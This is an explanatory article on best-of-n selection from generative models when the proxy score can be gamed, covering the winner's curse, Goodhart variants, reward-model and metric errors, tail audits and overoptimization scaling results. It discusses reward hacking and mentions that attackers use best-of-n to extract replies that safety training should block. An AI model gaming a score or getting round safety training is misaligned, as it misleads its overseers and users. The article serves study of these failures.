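# Best-of-n selection from generative models when the score can be gamed

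## What best-of-n selection does and how its score can mislead

Best-of-n selection is a way to get a better output from a generative model without changing the model. The model (the generator) produces several outputs for one request, a scoring procedure gives each a number, and the user receives the output with the highest number. The method requires only a generator that can be run repeatedly and a score that can be computed. Its weakness is that the score is only a proxy for what the user wants. Generating more outputs raises the chance of finding a very good one, but also the chance of finding one whose score is far too high for its quality.

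The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw n outputs, the candidates, independently from the generator for the same prompt.
2. Compute the score of each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

Best-of-n selection with n = 1 is ordinary sampling. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, mention several uses in language models. At run time, a system can draft many answers to a hard question and return the best-scoring one, which takes extra computation. Developers also use the best-scoring answers as training data, as Meta did with its language model Llama 2. Attackers use the method to extract replies that a model's safety training should have prevented. A programmer can also use it to choose among programs, with a test suite as the score, and a designer can use it to choose among images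 or molecules. Little of the mathematics depends on the output being text. Beirami and colleagues note that later work extended their main bound to generators with continuous outputs, such as diffusion models, which many image generators use.

The proxy score is the computable number that ranks the candidates, and true quality is what the user wants from the output. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish "proxy" reward from "true" (or "gold") reward. A common proxy is a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of outputs so that it can score a single output. Other proxies are verifiers, which judge whether an output is correct or acceptable, such as unit tests for code or a simulator for a robot's next action. True quality usually can't be measured at the moment of selection (otherwise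 one would rank by it), so experimenters replace it with a measure they trust more than the proxy, such as expert review or a second set of tests. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) points out that this replacement may be imperfect too, and that a study should state what it actually measures.

### What selection changes

If there are no ties, the winner of a best-of-n selection has a higher proxy score than a fresh output from the same generator with probability n/(n + 1). This is because each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the fresh one comes top with probability 1/(n + 1). The winner's win rate is therefore 80% at n = 4 and 98.5% at n = 64. Ties lower this rate. Beirami and colleagues count a tie as half a win and prove that the rate then cannot exceed n/(n + 1). For example, if the score is pass or fail and half of all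 outputs pass, the win rate never gets above 75%, however large n is.

The argument holds whatever the score measures. Random scores would also give a win rate of n/(n + 1), as measured by those same scores. A high win rate on the proxy score is therefore no evidence that selection has improved anything.

The other basic quantity is the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs away from the generator's own. It is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the output under selection divided by its probability under the generator. To work it out, rank all possible outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a single draw lands uniformly on the scale. The highest of n draws falls below a point u with probability uⁿ, which gives it the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average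 logarithm of that density is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

or 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 3.17 at n = 64. Sixteen times the computation buys about five times the divergence.

Earlier papers treated this formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the generator hardly ever produces the same output twice among n draws, as is normal for long texts. It is too high for prompts with few plausible answers. When the prompt asked for the capital of France, Beirami and colleagues found that it was too high even with about 20 candidates.

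Engineers like a small divergence because it suggests that selection has preserved the generator's other abilities, but it is a weak guard against a bad score. Wahi gives an inequality by which selection can change the average error by at most M times the square root of half the divergence, if the score's error lies within a range of width M. With the formula above, that limit is 0.56 M at n = 4. From about 20 candidates the limit exceeds M and is uninformative, because the average error can never change by more than M.

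Best-of-n selection can only return an output that the generator produced, so whatever the score, the chance of returning a given output is at most n times the chance of drawing it once. For example, if a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, a set of 64 candidates contains a correct solution about 6% of the time, and even a perfect verifier would fail the other 94% of the time.

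### The winner's curse

In an auction where every bidder estimates the value of the same item, the highest bid tends to come from the bidder who overestimated it most. Khalaf and colleagues apply this "winner's curse" to best-of-n: the candidate with the top score is disproportionately likely to have been scored too high. This can happen even if the scorer is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The optimizer's curse* that, for decisions in general, choosing by unbiased estimates still leads to options that turn out worse than estimated on average.

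Suppose the true quality of candidates has a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds random noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws as 1.77, so the best of 16 candidates scores about 2.5 (1.77 × 1.41) above the average candidate. Quality accounts for half of the variance in the scores, so the winner's true quality is only about 1.25 above average, and its score overstates that quality by about 1.25.

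When quality and noise are normally distributed, the share of the winner's lead that is real equals the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus the variance of noise. If the candidates differ twice as much in quality and the noise stays the same, the share rises to 80% and the overstatement falls to about 0.8. The worst case is a generator whose candidates are much alike in quality, because their ranking then depends mostly on noise.

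Hu and Tang checked the rule on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model proposed four rewrites, and they compared the winner's lead on the small set of test items used to choose it with its lead on other items. With 16 test items, between 1% and 51% of the measured lead was real, depending on the model and the task. The normal model predicted this share to within 0.064 on average across their settings, but overestimated it where a few rewrites were catastrophically bad.

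Scott Garrabrant points out in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that when noise is the only problem, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, though one should expect less from it than its score suggests. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, separates overestimating the winner from choosing the wrong one, and notes that regret depends only on which option one chooses, not on its estimated value.

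That advice can fail when the scorer occasionally makes very large errors. Suppose its error is tiny for nearly every candidate but enormous for one in a thousand. With several thousand candidates, the top score almost certainly goes to one with an enormous error, and the winner is no better than an average draw. A candidate ranked slightly lower would have been a better choice. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, or how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the problem, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

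If the score's errors are unrelated to quality, the winner is on average at least as good as a single random draw, because a better candidate is always at least as likely to win as a worse one. Selection can do worse than a random draw only if high scores go with poor quality among at least some candidates.

### Four ways for score and quality to part

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. Only some of them can affect best-of-n with a fixed generator.

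Regressional Goodhart is the same effect as the winner's curse. Selecting for the score also selects for the difference between score and quality. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot-tall person is probably a worse player than the best player, who may be much shorter. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, a score stops tracking the goal at unusual values. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, who needed leg braces to walk. The relation between height and basketball skill holds over the ordinary range but doesn't extend to him. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The score may be too simple a model, with errors that are small in ordinary cases and large outside them, or the relation itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low at speeds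 above those it was designed for. Both can happen in best-of-n, because developers fit a reward model to typical outputs, while selection with a large n picks outputs with unusually high scores, where there was little training data.

A score that is accurate on average can still mislead about the top-ranked option. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on its data, but whose top-ranked option delivers nothing because it lies where data are sparse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal case as harder to anticipate than the regressional case because behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning. It compares the extremal case to extrapolation and the regressional case to interpolation.

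Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to achieve a goal by changing something that is correlated with it but does not cause it. Basketball players tend to be tall, for example, but taking up basketball won't make a person taller. Garrabrant notes that this problem goes away when one only samples options and chooses among them, so plain best-of-n avoids it. The problem returns when the operator intervenes on the generator. Suppose long answers have scored well because thorough answers tend to be long. Instructing the generator to write longer answers will then raise the score through padding, without making the answers more thorough. Manheim and Garrabrant add that a mistaken causal model still does harm under pure selection, through extra noise or failures at the extremes. If the score rewards length, best-of-n will select a padded answer whenever the generator writes one.

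Adversarial Goodhart requires another party or optimisation process that shapes the candidates based on how they will be scored. For best-of-n, the most important case is a generator trained on the same score.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that its regressional category does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The historical objection looks right, but the taxonomy is still useful for best-of-n selection, because noise calls for a discount on the winner's score, whereas failure at the extremes can be a reason not to pick the highest-scoring sample.

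### Errors that do no harm

A scorer can give every candidate the wrong score and still select the best one. In Wahi's example, the proxy score equals true quality plus a constant, so the candidates stay in the correct order and best-of-n returns the same output as it would with the true score. The same holds for any distortion that preserves the order, such as squaring scores that are all positive, because step 3 uses only the ranking. A judge that adds two points to every answer is therefore harmless, but one that adds two points only to answers in a confident tone can change which answer is selected.

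Reward models have an arbitrary constant in their scores. In the standard method of fitting them, the probability that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that adding the same amount to all rewards therefore leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Because people compare outputs for the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 3 on one question and 2 on another does not mean that the first answer is better.

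Best-of-n never compares a score with a fixed threshold, but other rules do. Beirami and colleagues also analyse "rewind-and-repeat", which keeps sampling until a candidate scores above such a threshold. A constant error matters a great deal under this rule. If every score is two points too high, the rule may accept the first candidate the generator produces.

### Gaming without a player

Best-of-n can lead to "gaming" or "reward hacking" (a rising proxy score while true quality stalls or falls) without anyone intending to exploit a loophole. The generator may have no information about the score, and it does not change between draws. If an exploit, meaning a candidate that scores high because of an error in the score, appears among the draws and has the highest score, step 3 selects it. Wahi stresses that a single best-of-n call can exploit a scorer without any learning.

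His numerical example has a generator with five possible outputs. One of them appears in 0.5% of draws and has a true quality of 0.10, well below the generator's average of 0.31, but the proxy gives it the top score of 1.00. Best-of-n selection therefore returns it whenever it is among the candidates, which happens in 27% of requests with 64 candidates and in more than 99% with 1,000.

An exploit can also be common. Wahi's second proxy makes its largest error on the generator's most common output, which is worthless and makes up half of all draws. With only four candidates, that output wins 94% of the time. This failure is easy to catch by reading a handful of ordinary outputs next to their scores. The rare exploit is much harder to find in advance, because a check of 100 ordinary outputs has only a 39% chance of including an instance of it.

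## Choosing the score and finding its errors

The exploits likely to appear in best-of-n selection depend on how the score is computed, because each kind of score has its own typical errors. The common kinds are trained reward models, language models that grade by a rubric, tests of correctness, and learned quality metrics.

### Trained reward models

Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. The developers then fit the model to people's choices between pairs of answers, so that a score difference of 1 means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. Collecting the comparisons is expensive, but scoring a candidate afterwards takes only one pass through the model, which usually takes less compute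 than generating the candidate did.

The best-known errors of reward models concern length and formatting, and they start in the comparisons used for training. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking recent sources. It is more accurate but also longer and more cautious, and the label does not show which of these differences decided the choice. If longer or tidier answers win often enough in the training data, the reward model learns to give higher scores for length and tidiness themselves. A quick test is to pad some answers with sentences that add nothing and see whether their scores rise.

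Developers can also miss a reward model's errors by testing it on other generators' outputs. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models for a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and varied how many of the training comparisons used that generator's own outputs. They treated a stronger reward model's rankings as correct. The reward model trained on none of the generator's own outputs ordered 76% of pairs correctly on a public dataset but only 59% of pairs from the generator. The one trained only on the generator's own outputs scored 63% and 66%. Ranking all five by accuracy on the public dataset almost exactly reversed their order on the generator's outputs. Best-of-n ranks only the generator's own outputs, so choosing the reward model from a leaderboard would have led to the wrong choice here.

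### Language models as judges

A language model can also grade candidates without special training. The operator gives it the prompt, a candidate and a rubric (a written list of criteria with a scale) and reads the grade from its reply. This avoids collecting comparisons but requires a full model call for every candidate, and the call is long if the model reasons before grading. The scale is also often coarse. On a scale from 1 to 7, many candidates share the top grade, and best-of-n then chooses among them at random.

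Judging of this kind can work well. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated many answers and checked them itself, which raised its reasoning performance above that of OpenAI's o1-Preview. Both models are now old, and a reasoning problem is probably easier to check than an essay.

Comparing candidates with each other may be more reliable than grading them one at a time. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes an entry to the yearly contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) that compares every pair of candidate translations in a round-robin vote. Its choices agreed much better with human judgements than those made by more standard methods of selecting by estimated quality. But a full round robin needs n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 120 for 16 candidates and 2,016 for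 64.

A rubric leaves out requirements that its author took for granted. When the organisers of the 2025 contest used language models as judges, they named the target language in the judges' instructions, because a scorer that sees no reference translation can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, add that some contestants had used the same judging method as a training signal, which tests a rubric far more severely than selection does.

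### Tests of correctness

For code, the score usually comes from running the program against unit tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. The tests take little compute to run, but somebody has to write them, and a program can pass all of them and still be wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often this happens and how it affects repeated sampling.

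Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems with modest test suites that later researchers had extended with many more tests. They accepted programs that passed the original tests and counted a program as correct if it passed the extended ones. For each problem, they drew at least 200 programs per model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, using models that ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o. Their procedure samples until a program passes. Best-of-n with a pass-or-fail score picks at random among the programs that pass, so it gives the same mix of accepted programs. When none passes, best-of-n returns a failing program, while their procedure returns nothing.

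Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often, and the relation was close to linear across several model families. One wrong program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

It follows that resampling has a ceiling. Drawing more programs makes it more likely that one of them passes, but it doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct. A weak model therefore cannot match a single attempt by a strong one, whatever the budget, if

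P(strong model correct) > P(weak model correct, given that its program passes).

We can calculate the accuracy ceiling from figures that Stroebl and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on HumanEval. They divide the problems into easy ones (58%), which the model solves 87% of the time, and hard ones (42%), which it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A single attempt is then correct 56% of the time. Among passing programs, 96.4% are correct on easy problems but only 37.4% on hard ones. With unlimited attempts, every problem eventually gets a passing program, and accuracy reaches 0.58 × 0.964 + 0.42 × 0.374, or 72%. The model therefore cannot match one that is right 75% of the time at the first attempt, however many samples it draws. Tests that accepted only 5% of wrong programs would raise the ceiling to 89%.

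In the same figures, 16% of the programs accepted at the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% at the second and 58% at the third. The share rises because most of the easy problems have already had a program accepted, so the remaining problems are mostly hard. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. For some models, such as Code Llama, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and they found no intuitive reason for the difference.

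The ceiling follows logically for any test that sometimes accepts wrong answers, but how low it lies has to be measured, and the evidence on that is narrower. Stroebl and colleagues studied short problems with human-written tests and models that are no longer current. The effect came largely from problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. Tests written by a language model might do worse, since they can also reject correct programs.

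In mathematics, a formal proof checker accepts no false proofs, so more samples can only help. Most automatic checks are weaker because they only compare the final answer with a known one. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) studies solutions that pass such a check with flawed reasoning. These solutions do no harm to someone who needs only the answer, but they are bad examples for a student who wants to learn the method.

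### Learned metrics for translation and images

Researchers train translation metrics on human ratings. Some metrics compare a translation with a human reference, and others, known as quality estimation metrics, use only the source text and the translation. Selection at run time normally has to use the second kind, because no reference exists yet. Scoring a translation takes one pass through a neural network, which is far faster than human grading. In the 2025 contest, annotators took between 23 and 101 seconds per segment of roughly a hundred words, depending on the language pair.

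The contest's organisers first published an automatic ranking that combined several metrics. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned at the time, in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose among candidate translations. Human judges then graded the leading systems in 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT had come first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16, but the human judges' grades put it statistically level with the best system in only two, English to Italian and English to Korean. For English to Japanese, they placed it between eighth and twelfth.

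The largest gap was in Egyptian Arabic. Human judges gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0, although GPT-4.1 was well behind in the automatic ranking. The organisers observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, an error that quality estimation would probably miss because its input usually doesn't specify the requested language.

Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had trained it to score well on two of these types of metric, and training can exploit a metric far more than choosing among a few candidates does, so its drop can't be attributed to best-of-n selection alone. Kocmi and colleagues note similar drops for other systems, at least some of which used metrics in training or selection, but they did not separate the two uses. For the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) planned to have humans evaluate every submitted system and no longer drop weak ones by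 automatic score.

A more direct test of selection gives a better result. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), four bilingual annotators graded English-to-Japanese translations from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. Each translation was either a single draw or the one a metric chose from 1,024 candidates. Selection raised human scores at every size, from 44.7 to 67.4 for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest, with 72 billion. With selection, the 7-billion model scored slightly higher than a single draw from the 32-billion model. Selection by a flawed metric can evidently improve translations a lot, although the test covered only 50 segments per model size. BLEU and chrF++, older metrics that count overlap with a reference, fell as the human scores rose, so an operator who checked the selection with either of them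 would have concluded that it was failing.

A metric can produce large gains from a weak starting point and still be poor at telling good translations apart. *In the Blind* (2026) compared three learned metrics with human judgements of the 2025 contest translations and found that each agreed with the human preference on only 56–58% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The metrics' correlations with human scores fell when the comparison covered only high-quality candidates, which are the ones that selection has to choose among when there are many candidates.

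Errors in the reference can also distort the score. *REBEAL* (2026) put deliberate errors into reference translations and ranked nine translation systems again. Five of the seven kinds of error had little effect on the ranking. However, swapping names and other entities reversed 8 of the 36 pairwise orderings under chrF and BERTScore, and 2 or 3 under two newer learned metrics. Anyone who scores candidates against reference answers should therefore check those answers first.

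Developers train some image scores on people's choices between two images for the same prompt. Other scores use a network trained to match pictures with captions to measure how closely an image fits the prompt. This second kind of score can be high for a picture that contains every object in the prompt but shows a hand with six fingers, because captions rarely mention fingers.

Not every suspected exploit is real. Kocmi and colleagues worried that a quality-estimation metric might give high scores to systems that copy the source text instead of translating it. They scored human references, plain copies and mixtures of the two. The references averaged 0.55 and the copies 0.23, and scores fell as more of the text was copied. An experiment like this takes an afternoon and works for any score, but it only covers errors that someone has thought of.

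### Why accuracy on pairs is not enough

Developers usually report the quality of a score as pairwise accuracy, the share of output pairs that the score puts in the same order as true quality. For best-of-n, this number is enough to judge a score in one case, when accuracy is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n, since the selection uses only the order of the scores.

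Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The adjustments depend on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order, so even a reward model that orders outputs perfectly can be inadequate for training. Razin and colleagues prove that training must be slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs a generator is likely to produce, however accurate the order is. Their lower bound on training time grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. They confirmed the effect by moving the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order, which made the generator improve more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models. The same change would not have affected best-of-n, which uses only the order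 of the scores, so a reward model's performance in training is a poor guide to how well it will select outputs.

The proposition is no reassurance for someone whose scorer orders 98% of pairs correctly. Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs are exploits that are worthless but score higher than everything else, and that the score orders all other pairs correctly. The scorer is then wrong only on pairs of an exploit and an ordinary output, which are 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 of all pairs, or just under 2%. Yet best-of-n returns an exploit whenever the set contains one, which happens 47% of the time with 64 candidates and 92% with 256.

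A scorer with much lower accuracy can be far better. If the score is quality plus noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, it orders only 75% of pairs correctly, but the highest-scoring of 256 candidates is on average about two standard deviations better than a typical output. This scorer's errors occur at all score levels and are mostly small, whereas the 98% scorer's errors are all among the highest-scoring outputs, which are the ones best-of-n selects.

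Ordinary benchmarks give almost no weight to the highest-scoring outputs. Two outputs drawn at random both fall in the top 1% of scores only once in 10,000 pairs, so a benchmark of a few thousand random pairs probably contains no such pair. A score that is more accurate on average is still preferable, other things being equal, but evaluators also need to check its accuracy among the top-scoring outputs.

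### Auditing the upper tail

The remedy is to grade high-scoring outputs directly, before the selection goes into use:

1. Choose prompts like those the system will receive, and draw a large pool of candidates for each, with the same generator and settings as in use.
2. Score the whole pool and rank the candidates within each prompt. Reward-model scores are not comparable between prompts.
3. Take the top 1% for each prompt and an equal number from around the median.
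4. Mix the two groups, hide the scores, and have trusted judges grade every output. The judges should not share the score's likely errors: professional translators can check a translation metric, for example, and a larger test suite can check a smaller one.
5. Compare the average grades of the two groups and the number of unacceptable outputs in each. Then check whether grades within the top group rise or fall as the score increases.

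The top 1% of the generator's outputs by score is a suitable group to examine when there are about 100 candidates, because the winner comes from it 63% of the time. With 16 candidates that happens only 15% of the time, so the top 6% is a better group. With a pass-or-fail test, the top group is everything that passes, and hard problems are worth examining separately because wrong answers that pass are concentrated there.

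In an invented example, 50 prompts have 400 candidates each, for a pool of 20,000. The top 1% is four candidates per prompt, or 200 in all, and the judges grade these and another 200 from the middle. Two judges grade each output and spend 90 seconds each, so the grading takes 20 hours in total. Suppose 40 of the top 200 are padded answers that never address the question. These average 20 out of 100, and the other 160 average 78.

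| Group (rank by score within each prompt) | Outputs | Average grade | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 2 | 100 | 58 | 34 |
| Ranks 3 and 4 | 100 | 75 | 6 |
| All of the top 1% | 200 | 66 | 40 |
| Around the median | 200 | 62 | 10 |

The top group has a higher average grade than the middle group, 66 compared with 62, but 20% of its outputs are unacceptable, compared with 5% in the middle group. Within the top group, candidates in third and fourth place are much better than typical ones, while those in first and second place are, if anything, worse. The top two ranks average 58, and their difference from the middle group's 62 could be chance, because their grades vary so widely that the average is uncertain by about 3 points either way. However, 34% of their outputs are unacceptable, which is too far above 5% to be chance. Best-of-400 would always return the first-place candidate,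 so on this evidence the score is not fit for selecting among 400 candidates, though it may be suitable for fewer.

If the padded answers all score in the top 1%, a random sample of 400 outputs would contain fewer than one of them on average. The audit finds 40 with the same effort, which is enough to show what they have in common. The developer can then correct the score for padding and repeat the audit on a fresh pool.

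Even if the audit finds no unacceptable outputs among the 200 top ones, the true failure rate among top outputs could still be as high as about 1.5% at 95% confidence, and somewhat higher if failures cluster on a few prompts. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 draws will most likely be absent from a pool of 20,000, so an audit of this size gives little assurance about selection from much larger sets.

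## How true quality changes as more samples are drawn

Selecting by score can work well with ten candidates and badly with a thousand, even when the score and the generator stay the same. A small example that can be solved exactly shows how this happens.

### One rare exploit

Suppose that each candidate has a probability q of being an exploit that always gets the top score and is worth nothing. The score ranks all other candidates correctly, and their quality takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often. A set of n candidates contains no exploit with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. In that case best-of-n returns the truly best candidate, whose expected quality is n/(n + 1). If the set does contain an exploit, the user gets an output of quality 0. Expected true quality is therefore

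(1 − q)ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

With q = 0.001, average true quality is 0.50 at n = 1, 0.94 at n = 31, 0.90 at n = 100 and 0.37 at n = 1,000. With more than about 700 candidates, selection is worse than taking a single output. The average proxy score keeps rising as n grows.

Adding one more candidate raises n/(n + 1) by a fraction 1/(n(n + 2)) of its value and lowers (1 − q)ⁿ by a fraction q of its value. The fractional gain shrinks roughly as 1/n², while the fractional loss stays the same. They balance near n = 1/√q, which is about 32 here (the exact best value is 31). If exploits were a hundred times rarer, the best n would therefore be only about ten times larger.

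True quality averages 0.90 at both n = 10 and n = 100, but the share of users who get a worthless output that exploits the score rises from 1% to almost 10%. At n = 31, where average quality is highest, the share is about 3%. Someone who cares more about avoiding these failures than about average quality should draw fewer than 31 candidates.

How far quality falls depends on the exploit's true quality. If that is 0.6 instead of 0, expected quality peaks at an n of about 50 and then falls towards 0.6. This is still better than the 0.50 expected from a single draw, so quality can decline after the peak and remain higher than it would be without selection.

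### What experiments found

In practice nobody knows q, and a trained reward model makes errors of many sizes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes with n for such models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then used each proxy to select answers from a fixed generator with 1.2 billion parameters, and recorded the gold scores of the selected answers.

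As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over a single draw and d is the square root of the KL divergence. They took the divergence from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only an upper bound. The constants α and β depend on the reward model: α is the gain per unit of d at the start, and β determines how fast the gain wears away. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

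They chose this formula using sets of up to 1,000 candidates, and it still predicted the gold scores accurately when they later tried sets of up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The extrapolation is modest, though, because d grows only from 2.4 at 1,000 candidates to 3.2 at 60,000.

The fitted curve declines much more slowly than the one in the exploit example. If a curve of this form also peaks at 31 candidates, it keeps 70% of its peak gain at 1,000 candidates and loses all of it only at about 52,000, whereas the exploit example loses all of its gain by about 700. This is plausibly because a reward model's errors vary from prompt to prompt in how common they are and how much they lower true quality, so they don't all take effect at the same n.

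Larger reward models were harder to game. Both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and β fell as the models grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried a larger generator, with 6 billion parameters. It started from better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller generator's. These results cover only two generators, but they suggest that a better generator does not make a weak score safer to use for selection.

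Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline in true quality, because with such noise a fixed share of the winner's lead in score reflects true quality at every n. Gao and colleagues suspect that extremal Goodhart is the main cause, but did not test this separately.

Their smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters selected "A sponge" from 10 candidates, an answer about a tornado from 100, and one about a pothole from 30,000. The gold model gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, only 0.48. The gold score is evidently a proxy too, and this kind of experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the smaller models.

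*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) had a firmer measure of true quality, because its 8,500 school-level mathematics problems had known answers. The researchers had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem, and trained a verifier to predict which solutions reached the right answer. On new problems, selection with a 6-billion-parameter verifier improved as the number of candidates rose to 400, then got worse. The researchers suggest that the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly eventually outweighs the benefit of searching. They used 100 candidates for most of their tests, which gave most of the benefit with a moderate amount of computation.

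The figure of 400 comes from one curve for one verifier, so it doesn't carry over to other tasks. But Cobbe and colleagues checked the selected answers against known solutions, so the decline didn't come from treating a reward model's scores as the truth.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates. They asked how the height of the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had also varied M but found no simple formula for its effect.

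As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain grew in line with the square root of log M. By this formula, doubling M from 150,000 to 300,000 raises the peak by less than doubling it from 600 to 1,200. Growth in proportion to M or the square root of M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as the square root of log M, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. The trend also held with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

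Aouad and colleagues also give a reason for the square root of the divergence in the earlier formula. They prove that if the true quality of candidates is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no selection method with a divergence of K nats can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. Even with a perfect score, the average gain can therefore grow at most in proportion to d. The assumption of normality is an idealisation, since the gold scores were skewed towards low values in four prompts they examined.

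### How often the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues' "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" theorem describes the shape of these curves. It applies to selection methods with a single setting, such as n, where raising the setting shifts probability towards higher proxy scores. For any two settings, the ratio of the density at the higher setting to the density at the lower one must increase with the score. The derivative of the log density with respect to the setting must also increase with the score.

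Best-of-n meets both conditions. Let u be an output's rank by proxy score among all outputs, scaled from 0 to 1. The selected output's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the density for 20 candidates divided by the density for 10 is 2u¹⁰, which rises with u. By the theorem, expected true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction exactly once.

To see why, consider the effect of one more candidate. Let r(u) be the average true quality of outputs at point u on the scale, and r′(u) its slope. If r is smooth, going from n candidates to n + 1 changes expected true quality by

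∫₀¹ r′(u)(1 − u)uⁿ du.

The integral has positive contributions (gains) where quality rises with the score and negative contributions (losses) where it falls. Suppose quality rises up to some point on the scale and falls beyond it. Each additional candidate multiplies the contribution from point u by u, so the gains, which come from lower on the scale, shrink faster than the losses. Once the losses outweigh the gains, they do so for every larger n, and true quality cannot recover. If quality instead falls and then rises, the same argument applies with the signs reversed.

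This leaves four possible shapes. Each row of the table is an invented example with quality between 0 and 1.

| Shape | Average quality, from the lowest scores to the highest | n = 1 | n = 20 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | rises evenly from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Reward hacking | rises evenly from 0 to 1, but is 0 for the top 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
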